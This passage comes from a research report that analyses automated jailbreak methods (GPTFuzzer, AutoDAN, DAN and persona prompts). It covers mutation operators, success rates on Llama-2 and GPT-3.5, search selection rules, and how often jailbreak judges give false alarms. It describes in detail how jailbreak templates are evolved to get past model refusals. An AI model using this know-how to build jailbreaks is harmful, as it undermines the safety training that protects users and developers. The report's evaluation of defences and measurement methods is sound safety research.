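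That change doesn't seem to have targeted only personas. Most of the attacks that disguise a question, for example by encoding it or translating it into another language, don't need a character, and they also failed more often after the switch. OpenAI may have added several specific defences or improved refusals in general. The January 2024 version may also have inherited the safeguard that Shen and colleagues found in November. In that case, the February drop shows the same patch reaching developers who had stayed on the general model name.

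By late 2024, DAN prompts usually failed on commercial products from many companies. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reported tests of 17 popular chatbots and text generators as of 10 November 2024. The team wrote five prompts for each jailbreak strategy and tried each prompt five times, and people checked the replies. DAN prompts succeeded between 7.5% and 9.2% of the time, depending on the kind of harmful content requested. Prompts the team classed as role play, which assigned characters such as an unethical scientist or a malicious hacker, succeeded between 48.5% and 69.9% of the time.

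Unit 42 suggests that developers may have specifically targeted DAN in recent updates. The contrast fits a narrow patch, since both kinds of prompt ask the model to answer as someone else. But the team did not measure DAN on earlier versions of these products, so its claim that DAN has become less effective relies on other people's findings on other models.

The two sets of prompts also differ in more than the character. DAN prompts mostly consist of claims that the rules don't apply, whereas role-play prompts include a reason for the character to discuss the harmful subject, so the answer seems to belong in the scene. The role-play prompts may have been better jailbreaks from the start. It would be fairer to change only DAN's name and backstory and try both versions of the prompt on models from before and after the patch.

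## Whether a mutated template still uses the persona strategy

Premise 2 is that a successful variant uses the same persona strategy as its seed, but GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN don't check this. They score a new template by how the target model responds to it, so a variant that has turned into a different kind of jailbreak counts as much as a reworded DAN. Whether a variant still relies on a persona depends on the seed and how the program altered it.

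### What GPTFuzzer's operators preserve

Each of GPTFuzzer's five mutation operators is a written instruction to ChatGPT. The table orders them from least to most likely to change the strategy rather than only the wording. This order is a judgment based on the instructions Yu and colleagues published.

| Operator | What ChatGPT has to do | What may happen to the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Reword every sentence but keep the meaning | Should stay the same |
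| Shorten | Condense long sentences but keep the overall meaning | May lose a part that mattered |
| Expand | Write three sentences to go in front of the seed | Stays, but may gain a second technique |
| Generate | Write a new template in a similar style with different content | May lose the persona or the suspension of the rules |
| Crossover | Combine two templates into one | May become a mixture of two strategies |

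Expand is unusual because it leaves the seed's wording unchanged. (Yu and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT insert new text inside the template, but it rarely managed to do this.) A filter that searched prompts for the exact text of a known template would still catch an expanded copy. Yu and colleagues used Expand to revive a template that had stopped working on the June version of GPT-3.5, so such a filter can't be what had blocked it.

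ChatGPT sometimes drops parts of a template that it should preserve. Yu and colleagues illustrate all five operators with a seed in which a villain has captured the hero and explains his plan. The seed describes the scene, tells the model to disregard the nature of its output, and begins the villain's speech for the model to continue. In the published examples, Rephrase and Shorten both drop the scene and the instruction to disregard the content. Rephrase also puts the speech into the third person, so the model would narrate the villain's plan instead of speaking as the villain, which is arguably storytelling and no longer a persona. Generate, which gives ChatGPT much more freedom, replaces the villain with a sorceress in a castle but keeps all three parts of the seed.

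The Crossover example departs furthest from the persona strategy. It merges the villain with a translation game, producing a translation bot that promises to correct a translation of the harmful question. A model that followed this template literally would discuss how to translate the question and might never answer it.

In the conference version of the paper, Yu and colleagues start from a template that invents a developer mode in which ChatGPT ignores OpenAI's content policies. The Generate mutation turns this into a translator mode that ignores the conventions of translation. The new template keeps the structure, with two replies side by side and a threat of reminders, but it no longer tells ChatGPT to ignore the content policies. Yu and colleagues present it as an example of mutation that maintains a template's "semantic integrity". Crossover preserves the persona strategy better here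 than in the villain example. It merges the developer mode with an all-knowing electronic guidebook. Both are characters without limits, and so is the merged character.

Yu and colleagues also checked by hand how well ChatGPT carried out the mutation instructions. For each operator, they mutated five templates five times and scored the results from 0 (irrelevant to the request) to 3 (exactly what they had asked for). Shorten averaged 2.73, Expand 2.60, Rephrase 2.21, Generate 1.90 and Crossover 1.63. The instructions for Rephrase and Shorten include keeping the meaning, so their scores indirectly indicate whether the mutated templates kept the persona strategy. The Generate score does not indicate this, because a template with a similar style and different content can score 3 even if it has no persona.

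Small changes can also add up. GPTFuzzer returns successful variants to the pool and may mutate them again, so a late variant can be several steps away from any human-written template. If each mutation preserved the strategy nine times in ten, only 59% of variants would still have it after five steps (this report's calculation, with an invented rate). Because the program selects for success, it would probably discard the translator mode, since a template that doesn't suspend the rules is unlikely to get harmful answers. But if a mutation adds a stronger technique, the program will keep the variant and build on it.

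### Seeds that are not personas

Yu and colleagues took their 77 seeds from the collection used in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), which sorted jailbreak prompts into three types. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports 78 prompts in that collection and summarizes the types. Pretending, the most common, draws the model into a hypothetical role-playing game. Privilege escalation makes the model act as if it had special powers or were in a mode without constraints. Attention shifting exploits the model's tendency to continue text, for example by asking what a Python function would print when its output would answer a harmful question.

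*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* classifies 17.96% of its 78 prompts as privilege escalation and 6.41% as attention shifting, or about 14 and 5 prompts by this report's calculation. Many prompts in these two smaller groups also involve pretending.

Most of the seeds therefore involve some pretence, but pretence doesn't always involve a persona. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", 2026) divides the same classification into finer components. It counts character role play as a persona but treats pretending in general as a change of scenario. A prompt that presents the question as a research experiment may state a research purpose or set a story in a laboratory, and neither requires the model to play a character. Other prompts argue that the model has a duty to help, or present the request as a computer program.

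Crossover can combine any of these with a persona. If GPTFuzzer drew two different templates at random from the original 78, at least one would be an attention-shifting prompt about 12% of the time (this report's calculation). It doesn't choose the template it alters purely at random, so the real share may be higher or lower. Combining a persona with an attention-shifting prompt could produce a DAN-like character who also has to complete a program. If that variant worked where DAN had failed, the persona might have contributed nothing.

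Yu and colleagues list the close resemblance between variants and seeds as a limitation. This resemblance suggests that most variants use strategies already in the seed pool. It doesn't show that each variant keeps its own parent's strategy, because Crossover can move an existing technique from one seed to another.

### Which operators gained most

Yu and colleagues tested each operator by itself on Llama-2-7B-Chat, starting from all 77 seeds and using 100 questions. The gains in the last column are this report's calculations.

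| Operators used | Best template | Best five together | Gain of best template over best seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered seeds) | 20% | 47% | |
| Shorten | 23% | 49% | 3 points |
| Rephrase | 32% | 59% | 12 points |
| Generate | 37% | 55% | 17 points |
| Expand | 39% | 65% | 19 points |
| Crossover | 47% | 72% | 27 points |
| All five | 60% | 87% | 40 points |

The two operators that must preserve meaning gained least. Rephrase reached only about half of the full program's 60%, but it should have come close to that figure if Llama-2 had resisted the seeds only because of their wording. Crossover, the operator most likely to bring in a second strategy, came closest. These results suggest that much of GPTFuzzer's success on this model came from changes beyond rewording.

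Results from a comparison method in the same paper support this reading. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times, following an earlier system called Masterkey, without using the target's replies to guide the rewriting. Across the models they tested, the rewritten templates performed about as well as human-written ones. On the Llama-2 models, all five together succeeded on fewer than 20% of questions. Shen and colleagues also reworded prompts without a guided search, using ones that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had stopped answering, and average success at least doubled. Rewording therefore helped much more on GPT-3.5, which showed clear signs of a patch against known templates. This would be expected if that patch depended on wording and Llama-2's resistance did not.

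Length could also explain the ordering. Expand adds three sentences each time, and Crossover must produce at least 100 words, while Shorten makes templates shorter. Yu and colleagues suggest that models like Llama-2 may be more vulnerable to longer jailbreak templates, though they say this needs further investigation. They also found that Crossover and Expand each accounted for about 25% of the generated templates, when equal shares would be 20%.

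If length is the reason, a long variant may still use the same strategy as its seed, and the ordering no longer counts against premise 2. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the operators that add material of another kind also add the most text. A fair test would pad a seed with neutral sentences until it was as long as an expanded variant. Another option is to limit length throughout the search. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) does this, always shortening prompts of more than 100 words and expanding those of fewer than 10 when it mutates them. Its search starts only from persona prompts, so it can't import a strategy from another kind of seed, though the language model that does the rewriting could still add one.

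A lack of variety may also have limited Rephrase's performance. Repeated paraphrases of the same templates may soon become similar, and the full program did better than any single operator, including Crossover.

### A suspicious row and a second test

The result for Generate is doubtful. Its figures, 37% and 55%, are identical to those in the same table for a version of GPTFuzzer that picks seeds at random. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The conference version has new figures for random selection, 34.3% and 55.5%, which are close to the old ones, so if one row is wrong, it is probably the one for Generate.

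The conference paper can't confirm the Generate result because Yu and colleagues tested the operators differently there. They removed one operator at a time and kept the other four, rather than using each operator alone. They also used harder questions, on which none of the 77 seeds had worked. The full program's best template succeeded on 57.8% of questions, averaged over five runs. The figure fell to 51.4% without Expand, 52.4% without Crossover, 54.4% without Generate, 55.3% without Shorten and 55.6% without Rephrase.

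Expand and Crossover again matter most, and Shorten and Rephrase least, but the differences are small. The full program's result had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across the five runs, and only the drops for Expand and Crossover are well above that. A small drop doesn't show that an operator is useless, because the other four can partly make up for its removal. Rephrase added 12 points when it was the only operator, but removing it from the full set lowered the result by about 2 points.

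The pattern is therefore fairly reliable at the two ends of the scale, even without the doubtful row, but not in the middle. In the first experiment, Generate did better than Rephrase when measured by the best template but worse when measured by the best five, and the differences are small enough to be chance. A reliable result for Generate would have been the most informative about the persona strategy, because Generate is the operator that should create a new character and story while keeping the general approach.

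### AutoDAN's rewordings

AutoDAN has much less room to change strategy. All its variants descend from one DAN prompt, and Liu and colleagues wanted them to stay close to it because it had already worked in some settings. To make the first population, GPT-4 revises the DAN prompt with an instruction not to change its length. The search then alters these versions in three ways:

- It exchanges sentences. The program splits two prompts into sentences, cuts both at up to five matching points, and randomly decides which of the resulting pieces to swap. Each pair of parents has a 50% chance of going through this step.
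- It swaps synonyms. Each word gets the average score of the prompts that contain it, which the program then averages with the word's score from the previous round. High-scoring words can replace near-synonyms in other prompts.
- It has GPT-4 revise a whole prompt again. This happens to only 1% of the new prompts in a round.

Exchanging sentences resembles GPTFuzzer's Crossover, but the parents here are rewordings of the same text. The exchange can't add a translation game or a computer program, because none of the prompts contains one. It could repeat or drop a sentence if GPT-4 had put the same content in different places in the two versions. GPT-4 could also introduce a new idea while revising, though its instruction makes this unlikely.

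Length is also an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4 has to keep it constant. The original DAN had a success rate of 2.3% on Llama-2, which AutoDAN raised to 56.2% without scoring individual words and to 60.8% with it. Rewording a persona template can evidently make a very large difference, which seems to contradict the weak results for GPTFuzzer's Rephrase.

Part of the explanation is that AutoDAN evolves a separate prompt for each request and has access to the model's internal probabilities. Liu and colleagues tried each evolved prompt on the next 20 requests in the list. On Llama-2, success fell from 60.8% to 28.1%, close to the 32% that Rephrase achieved with its best template. The two figures come from different questions and judges, so the match may be accidental. But about half of AutoDAN's success on this model seems to have come from fitting a prompt to one request, and that part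 is weak evidence about whether DAN works in general.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of making the first population, using 100 requests and Llama-2. The search succeeded on 51% of requests when GPT-4 reworded the DAN prompt, and on 33% when the program replaced each word with a dictionary synonym with 10% probability. They counted successes using the list of refusal phrases. They also found GPT-4's versions more fluent and sensible. The comparison covers only the starting population, not GPT-4's later revisions.

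The 33% success rate with random synonyms is more informative for premise 2 than the 51% with GPT-4's rewrites. GPT-4 can change the emphasis of a sentence or make a threat more convincing while keeping the character. Random synonyms can hardly turn DAN into another kind of jailbreak, so if success is still many times higher than with the original prompt, the wording must have mattered a great deal.

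A simpler form of AutoDAN started from DAN and used basic synonym replacement instead of GPT-4. It succeeded on 41.5% of all 520 requests against Llama-2. Liu and colleagues then tried its evolved prompts on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had probably already patched against DAN. The prompts succeeded on 45.4% of requests by the phrase list and 48.5% by the second check. This is probably the best support for premise 2 in either paper, because the variants almost certainly kept the character and the suspension of its rules, and they worked on a model that refused the original nearly every time.

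### How to check whether the strategy survived

No published study appears to have measured how many of GPTFuzzer's or AutoDAN's successful variants keep the strategy of their seeds. Researchers have built most of the tools needed to measure this, though for other purposes.

The most direct method is to have people label the templates. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), three researchers independently sorted 448 jailbreak prompts by strategy, with a separate class for hybrids. The same procedure could work for variants if the labellers saw seeds and variants in random order, without knowing which was which or which had succeeded. Otherwise they might see a persona in a variant only because they knew its seed was DAN.

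Agreement between labellers needs care when nearly all templates are of one type. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of templates on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose both call 90% of templates personas and they agree on 90% of the templates. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so κ is only 0.44 (this report's calculation). The impressive 90% would hide frequent disagreement about the unusual templates, which are the ones that matter for drift.

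Whether a variant counts as the same strategy can also depend on the labels. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) divides jailbreaks into seven families. One covers both impersonation and fictional scenarios, and another covers privilege escalation. With these labels, a variant that replaced a villain's speech with a story told by a narrator could stay in the same family, even though the model no longer speaks as someone else. A variant that replaced DAN with an invented developer mode could move to a different family, even though both get the model to answer as a version of itself without rules. Finer labels like those in *SoK* would avoid this by separating the character, the suspension of the rules and any added argument.

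Automatic checks take less effort but are so far cruder. *AutoAdv* (2025) assigns successful prompts to 28 categories by searching for keywords. The word "scenario" counts towards both role play and hypothetical framing, so a prompt can receive either label without containing a character. *EasyJailbreak* (2024), a toolkit for building attacks, can discard variants that a language model judges to be off topic. This would remove a variant that no longer contained the harmful question, but not one that presented the question as a translation game instead of using a persona.

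Some researchers treat the products of mutation as new strategies. *DARWIN* (2026) begins with 50 strategies and expands the pool to 200, partly by collecting more and partly through crossover and 15 mutation operators. It removes candidates that are too close in meaning to others and keeps those that work well enough on a small open model. If these are separate strategies, a patch that blocks one and misses another isn't necessarily narrow. But two templates can differ in meaning and still use the same strategy, as the villain and sorceress stories do.

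Labelling can show which variants still contain a persona, but not whether an added sentence made the jailbreak succeed. To test that, researchers would need sets of templates that differ in only one respect. They could compare an expanded DAN prompt with the original, with the original plus neutral text as long as the added sentences, and with the added sentences alone. If the padded version worked as well as the expanded one, the extra length would be enough to explain the effect. If the added sentences worked alone, the persona would not have been needed.

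## How much of the success comes from search and scoring errors

Premise 3 is that variants succeed too often for the patch to be a broad but imperfect defence. The best success rates of GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN can't establish this by themselves, because both programs search for variants that work and so find rare successes as well as common ones. An automatic judge also sometimes scores a harmless reply as a jailbreak, and a long search creates many opportunities for this error.

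### How GPTFuzzer picks templates to mutate

In each round, GPTFuzzer has to choose which template in its pool to mutate next. If it always chose the most successful one, it would neglect templates that it had barely tried. A standard compromise is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each template the score

r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average reward, N is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the program has picked the template, and c is a constant. The program picks the template with the highest score. The first term favours templates whose variants have worked, and the second favours neglected ones. Suppose c is 0.5 and the program has completed 400 rounds. It will then prefer a template that it has picked 3 times without success to one that it has picked 99 times, unless the second has an average reward above 0.69 (this report's example).

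Yu and colleagues found that UCB concentrates too heavily on the descendants of a few templates. Their own rule, MCTS-Explore, is a version of Monte Carlo tree search that places each variant below the template it came from. The program starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the branch with the best score until it reaches a template without variants. At each step it has a 10% chance of stopping early, which lets it return to templates that already have variants. The reward for success also shrinks deeper in the tree, which discourages the program from following one line of descent too far.

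Yu and colleagues compared the selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat in both versions of their paper, with 50,000 queries and all five mutation operators each time. The 2024 version used only questions on which none of the 77 seeds had worked.

| Selection rule | Best template, 2023 | Best five, 2023 | Best template, 2024 | Best five, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each template in turn (round-robin) | 29% | 59% | 29.2% | 56.6% |
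| Random | 37% | 55% | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary tree search | not tested | not tested | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 57.8% | 85.0% |

Guided selection roughly doubled the success rate of the best template compared with taking templates in turn. This suggests that good variants were uncommon and that the program needed feedback to find them. If most variants had worked on Llama-2, the choice of selection rule should hardly have mattered, because any rule would soon have found a good one.

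Even the 29% from the round-robin search overstates how well a typical variant does. It is the score of the best of about 500 templates, and the search still discards variants that fail on every question.

### AutoDAN's fitness score and results

AutoDAN uses more detailed feedback than GPTFuzzer. When a model refuses, GPTFuzzer records only that the variant failed. AutoDAN's fitness score is the log-probability of a compliant opening, so it can rank refused prompts by how close they came to working.

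Liu and colleagues choose parents for the next round with probability proportional to e^S, where S is the fitness score. Since S is the logarithm of the probability of the compliant opening, e^S is that probability. A prompt that makes the opening ten times as likely is therefore ten times as likely to become a parent (this report's derivation). Over many rounds, the program can build on improvements that someone reading the model's replies would not see.

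This feedback has limits. Liu and colleagues report that the search did poorly on Llama-2 with robust system prompts. They compare the problem to vanishing gradients, where a neural network barely learns because its training signal is close to zero.

Their main results use the 520 AdvBench requests and cover Vicuna, Llama-2 without a system prompt, and Guanaco, another open model built on the original Llama. The first figure in each cell comes from the list of refusal phrases and the second from the GPT-4 check.

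| Method | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DAN prompt | 34.2% / 33.9% | 36.2% / 35.4% | 2.3% / 3.5% |
| GCG | 97.1% / 87.5% | 98.1% / 97.5% | 45.4% / 43.1% |
| AutoDAN, simpler version | 97.3% / 95.0% | 98.3% / 94.6% | 56.2% / 58.5% |
| AutoDAN, full version | 97.7% / 91.7% | 98.5% / 93.7% | 60.8% / 65.6% |

The scores on Vicuna and Guanaco provide little evidence about patches, since the unaltered DAN prompt already worked on about a third of the requests. Only Llama-2 resisted the original prompt but not the variants.

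GCG, the comparison method, also uses the model's internal probabilities, but it adds a string of mostly meaningless text to the request instead of a persona. It still succeeded on 45% of requests against Llama-2. A search with this much access to the model can evidently defeat its refusals often, whatever text it starts from, so AutoDAN's 61% success rate is only partly due to the DAN persona.

The persona templates did have an advantage when Liu and colleagues tried the finished prompts on a different model. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts that GCG had developed on Llama-2 succeeded on 16.5% of requests, compared with 65.8% for AutoDAN's. Those figures are more relevant to premise 3, because the search had no access to GPT-3.5 and couldn't adapt to it. If OpenAI had already patched DAN by then, the patch covered these variants badly. But AutoDAN's prompts succeeded on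 only 0.8% of requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the success rate of the same variants can depend heavily on the model tested.

### Rewriting without feedback

The Masterkey rewriting test is the most useful control for premise 3. Five unguided rewrites of the best human-written template together succeeded on fewer than 20% of questions on the Llama-2 models. A patch that depended only on wording should have failed against these rewrites, because they would have changed most of the words.

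Simple rewording usually failed. By this report's calculations, each of the five attempts succeeded less than 4.4% of the time if they were independent, but could have succeeded close to 20% of the time if they all worked on the same questions.

Yu and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to the lack of feedback and varied mutation operators, and conclude that rewriting alone is inadequate against well-aligned models. This supports their case for GPTFuzzer as an attack tool, but it weakens the case that the safety patch is narrow, because a search that needs feedback and added material to succeed is finding jailbreaks that ordinary rewording does not.

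The comparison isn't entirely fair to Masterkey because GPTFuzzer's five templates were the best of about 267 (this report's calculation from a budget of 80,000 queries at 300 per template), whereas Masterkey had only five in total. The control also started from a strong template. A direct test of a patch would have ChatGPT repeatedly rewrite templates that the patch had blocked, and would count every result.

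### The 46 questions that no seed had opened

One of GPTFuzzer's experiments comes close to such a test. It used the 46 questions for which no human-written template had worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each run stopped at the first success or after 500 queries. Yu and colleagues tried four sets of seeds, one of which consisted of the 47 seeds that had never worked.

They report how many questions the program succeeded on and the average number of queries it used. Dividing the number of successes by the total number of queries gives a rough success rate for a single attempt. This rate, shown in the last column, is this report's own calculation.

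| Starting seeds | Questions opened | Average queries | Success per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best five | 46 of 46 | 22.47 | 4.5% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 105.62 | 0.93% |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 177.54 | 0.53% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 358.91 | 0.13% |

The calculation assumes that the average counts each failed question as 500 queries, but Yu and colleagues don't say whether it does. If they averaged over only the successes, the last figure would be 0.10%.

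It also assumes that the success rate stayed constant during a run, which seems about right for the failed seeds. At a constant rate, succeeding on 21 of 46 questions within 500 queries would take an average of about 375 queries per question, including the failures (this report's calculation). The reported average is 359.

There is good reason to expect a constant success rate. A variant joins the pool only if it works, and the run ends when one does, so unless Yu and colleagues carried templates over from one question to the next, the search had no earlier successes to build on. ChatGPT made every variant directly from human-written seeds, and the selection rule could only rotate through the least-used seeds. So although GPTFuzzer is a guided search, these runs were in effect unguided, and their success rate per query is close to the rate for unselected variants that premise 3 requires.

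The rows of the table are also consistent with each other on this reading. If the program used all 77 seeds equally often, the separate rates for the working and failed seeds would predict an overall rate of 0.44%, close to the observed 0.53%. On the same assumption, variants of the best five seeds would account for about two-thirds of the successes (this report's calculations). Llama-2's weakness was concentrated in a few templates that Meta had evidently never blocked.

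The failed seeds matter most to the narrow-patch argument because they are the only ones that Meta might have blocked completely. Their variants worked about once in 790 attempts, so by the definition of coverage, Llama-2 refused about 99.87% of them. This looks much more like the broad but leaky model in the earlier example than the narrow one.

This doesn't show that Llama-2 had a broad patch against personas, since the 46 questions were the hardest of the 100 and coverage would probably be lower on the rest. Many variants may also have been poor jailbreaks that would fail on any model with some safety training, and they can't be excluded from the count without an earlier version of Llama-2 on which the seeds worked. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that variants of blocked templates often succeed.

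Yu and colleagues repeated the single-question experiment for the conference version, using all 77 seeds and 100 questions on which every seed had failed. Averaged over five runs, the program succeeded on 90 questions with Llama-2, using 345 queries per question, and on about 97 with the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, using 225. These results imply success rates of roughly 0.26% and 0.43% per query (this report's calculations). These estimates are less reliable than the earlier ones, because to succeed on this many questions at a constant rate, the program should have needed only about 196 and 140 queries per question. Successes came later in the runs than a constant rate predicts, and the paper does not explain why.

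The GPT-3.5 result is useful because the January 2024 version came after OpenAI had made public templates much less effective. The 0.43% rate seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that prompts reworded without a search succeeded 27% to 39% of the time on the November version. The choice of questions may explain much of the gap, because the November version answered many of Shen and colleagues' questions without any template, while Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which every seed had failed. Whether Premise 3 looks true on closely related models can therefore depend on which questions the tester asks.

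### What 50,000 queries can find

The failed seeds did far better in GPTFuzzer's larger experiment, where the program tried every new template on 100 questions. Starting from the 47 seeds that had never worked on Llama-2, it found a template that succeeded on 53% of the questions, and its best five templates together succeeded on 93%. These figures are close to those for all 77 seeds, so starting from failed seeds was almost no disadvantage when the program could make many attempts.

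These results are compatible with a 0.13% success rate per query in the smaller experiment. The 100 questions included the 54 easier ones, and a variant that worked on even one of them could stay in the pool and produce further variants, so the program could now learn from its successes. The 53% is also the best score among about 500 templates, not a typical one.

Yu and colleagues' method produces a score for each of those 500 templates. The average of all the scores, including those of discarded templates, would show how common working variants were, though the search would still have influenced the later templates. An average over the first round of mutations would be better, because the program would not yet have selected any mutations. The paper gives only the scores of the best template and the best five.

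The final score can also depend more on the seeds than on the target. Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of search on ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, again starting only from templates that had failed on every question. The search reached 100% success on ChatGPT but only about 40% on Vicuna, probably because ChatGPT had three such seeds and Vicuna had only one. These rates alone make Vicuna look safer, but human-written templates worked far more often on Vicuna than on ChatGPT.

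### Why judge errors matter more in a search

Yu and colleagues trained GPTFuzzer's classifier on ChatGPT's replies, then compared it with four other judges on 1,540 replies they had kept out of training.

| Judge | Real jailbreaks caught | Harmless replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| List of refusal phrases | 34.3% | 8.8% |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 12.3% |
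| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 8.2% |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 94.1% | 2.7% |

The classifier did best on both measures, but the two kinds of error affect a search differently. If the judge misses a real jailbreak, the program uses more queries and may find another. If the judge flags a harmless reply in the single-question experiment, the program stops and wrongly counts the question as a success.

The 2.7% false-positive rate can't apply to Llama-2's replies. At that rate, 500 queries per question would almost certainly produce at least one false positive for each, and the failed seeds would have appeared to succeed on all 46 questions. They appeared to succeed on 21, so the classifier must make far fewer mistakes on Llama-2's refusals than on ChatGPT's.

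Even so, a very low error rate could explain all the successes in the failed-seed run. That run used about 16,500 queries, so if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.13% of harmless replies, it would produce 21 false successes, the number reported. The same rate would account for about 10 of the 43 successes with all seeds, but only about one of the 46 with the best five (this report's calculations).

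So it isn't certain that the failed seeds led to answers to any of the 46 questions. Most of the successes may well be real, and reading 21 replies would show which ones are. If any are false, Llama-2's estimated coverage of these variants would be even higher than 99.87%.

False alarms can also misdirect the larger search, a risk that Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A template joins the pool if the judge flags at least one of 100 replies. About 12% of useless templates would join at a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, and about 94% at a rate of 2.7%.

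The reward system makes this worse. A template that appears to work on at least one question receives at least 0.2, even after the deduction for depth. By this report's calculation from the published algorithm and settings, a variant made directly from a human-written seed receives exactly 0.2 whether it works on one question or 40. A single false alarm can therefore give a useless template the same reward as a fairly good one.

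But random false alarms can't explain the scores at the end of the 50,000-query run. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, the best of 500 useless templates would score only about 8 or 9 out of 100 (this report's calculation). The best template from the failed seeds scored 53. The judge could produce that score by mistake only if it repeatedly misclassified the same kind of reply.

### When the character talks but gives nothing away

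Such repeated mistakes are possible because persona templates change how refusals sound. In one example labelled by Yu and colleagues, a character called BISH calls the request interesting, then suggests an honest conversation with the friend involved. They count this reply as a refusal, but it contains none of the phrases on AutoDAN's list, so matching against that list would classify it as a jailbreak.

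A search that rewards this kind of reply could evolve templates that change the model's tone without getting any harmful information. GPTFuzzer's classifier has some protection against this because its training data included such replies. But all the labelled replies came from ChatGPT responding to the original templates, so mutated templates on Llama-2 might produce evasions the classifier had never seen.

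AutoDAN is more exposed to scoring errors, since the list of refusal phrases also determines when its search stops. Liu and colleagues checked their judges against the majority view of five people on 50 Llama-2 replies to GCG prompts. The people and the phrase list each counted seven successes (14%), but they agreed on only 76% of the replies, so only one reply was counted as a success by both (this report's calculation). The phrase list was therefore wrong about six of its seven successes and missed six real ones.

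GPT-4 did much better. It agreed with the people on 90% of the replies and counted 12 successes, which must have included all seven real ones and five false alarms (this report's calculation), a false-alarm rate of about 12% on the harmless replies. If the same rate applied to AutoDAN's replies from Llama-2, the checked success rate of 65.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 61%. This correction is approximate because the sample was small and came from another kind of attack, but it suggests that AutoDAN's result on Llama-2 is mostly real.

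GPT-4's false-alarm rate varies with the kind of reply. The original DAN prompt scored only 3.5% on Llama-2 by the same check, which would be impossible if GPT-4 flagged 12% of all refusals. GPT-4 probably recognizes blunt refusals easily and makes most of its errors on evasive or confused answers. A successful search produces fewer blunt refusals and more of these harder cases, so an error rate measured on replies to the seeds may be too low for replies to the variants.

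### Stricter judges

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that earlier judges significantly overstated how effective jailbreaks were, compared with human judgment. They also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable. The model may agree to help and then give a poor answer, which a judge looking only for refusals would count as a full success.

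The judge, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to check whether each reply is an explicit refusal, in which case the score is zero. The language model also rates how convincing and how specific the reply is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A vague answer therefore scores low even if it contains no refusal. Under the prompt printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge must choose the higher rating when unsure, which still favours the attacker.

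*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared StrongREJECT and five other judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The first set had 400 replies, including refusals. The second had 330 replies without refusals, and people considered only 73 of them successful jailbreaks. The most accurate judge was JADES, which splits a harmful question into parts and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

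Judges based on a single overall verdict did worse. On the second set, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it labeled jailbreaks were not. Mu also found weaker agreement for JailbreakRadar's judge, which counts incomplete or fictionalized content as a success. Some of the high success rates that Chu and colleagues reported for public templates may therefore be slightly inflated, but their rates of 0% to 2% on Llama 3 could be inflated by at most two percentage points.

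A long search can still produce false successes even with a better judge. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unsuccessful replies in Mu's first set as successes. Its error rate on a stream of blunt refusals might be much lower, but a search with 500 attempts per question needs a false-alarm rate far lower than Mu's few hundred examples could measure. People can't read every reply in such a search, but they can read the ones the program counts as final successes.

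The strictest judge is not always the best one for measuring a patch, because a low StrongREJECT score could come from either a wrong answer or a refusal. If the model tries to answer and gets the facts wrong, the patch has failed, even though the attacker gains little. If a character like BISH chats pleasantly but withholds the information, the model has still refused, and the patch may have worked. Testers measuring how broad a patch is should therefore record separately whether the model tried to answer and how good the answer was.

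## Whether the persona is what defeats the refusal

Premise 4 is that the persona, rather than another part of the template, gets the variant past the model's refusal. The main alternative explanations are the template's instructions about the form of the reply and the reasons it gives the model to answer.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work on safety-trained models. One is mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses much more varied text than safety training, so a model has abilities that its safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 could follow requests written in Base64, but its safety training probably included none for it to refuse.

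The other reason is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form (the notation is this report's), training maximizes

E[R] − β KL(π, π₀) + γ E[log π(x)].

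R is the reward for replies that people prefer, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and x is ordinary text. The KL term measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of π₀. Safety training acts through R, while the other two terms discourage the model from losing earlier behaviors, such as continuing a text in the way it began. A prompt can exploit that behavior by making a refusal an unlikely continuation.

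In Wei and colleagues' analysis, the DAN prompt defeats refusals in two ways. Its many instructions for playing the character exploit the model's training to follow instructions. It also requires the reply to start with DAN's name as a label, and a refusal seldom follows such a label in ordinary text. The label might therefore matter as much as the character.

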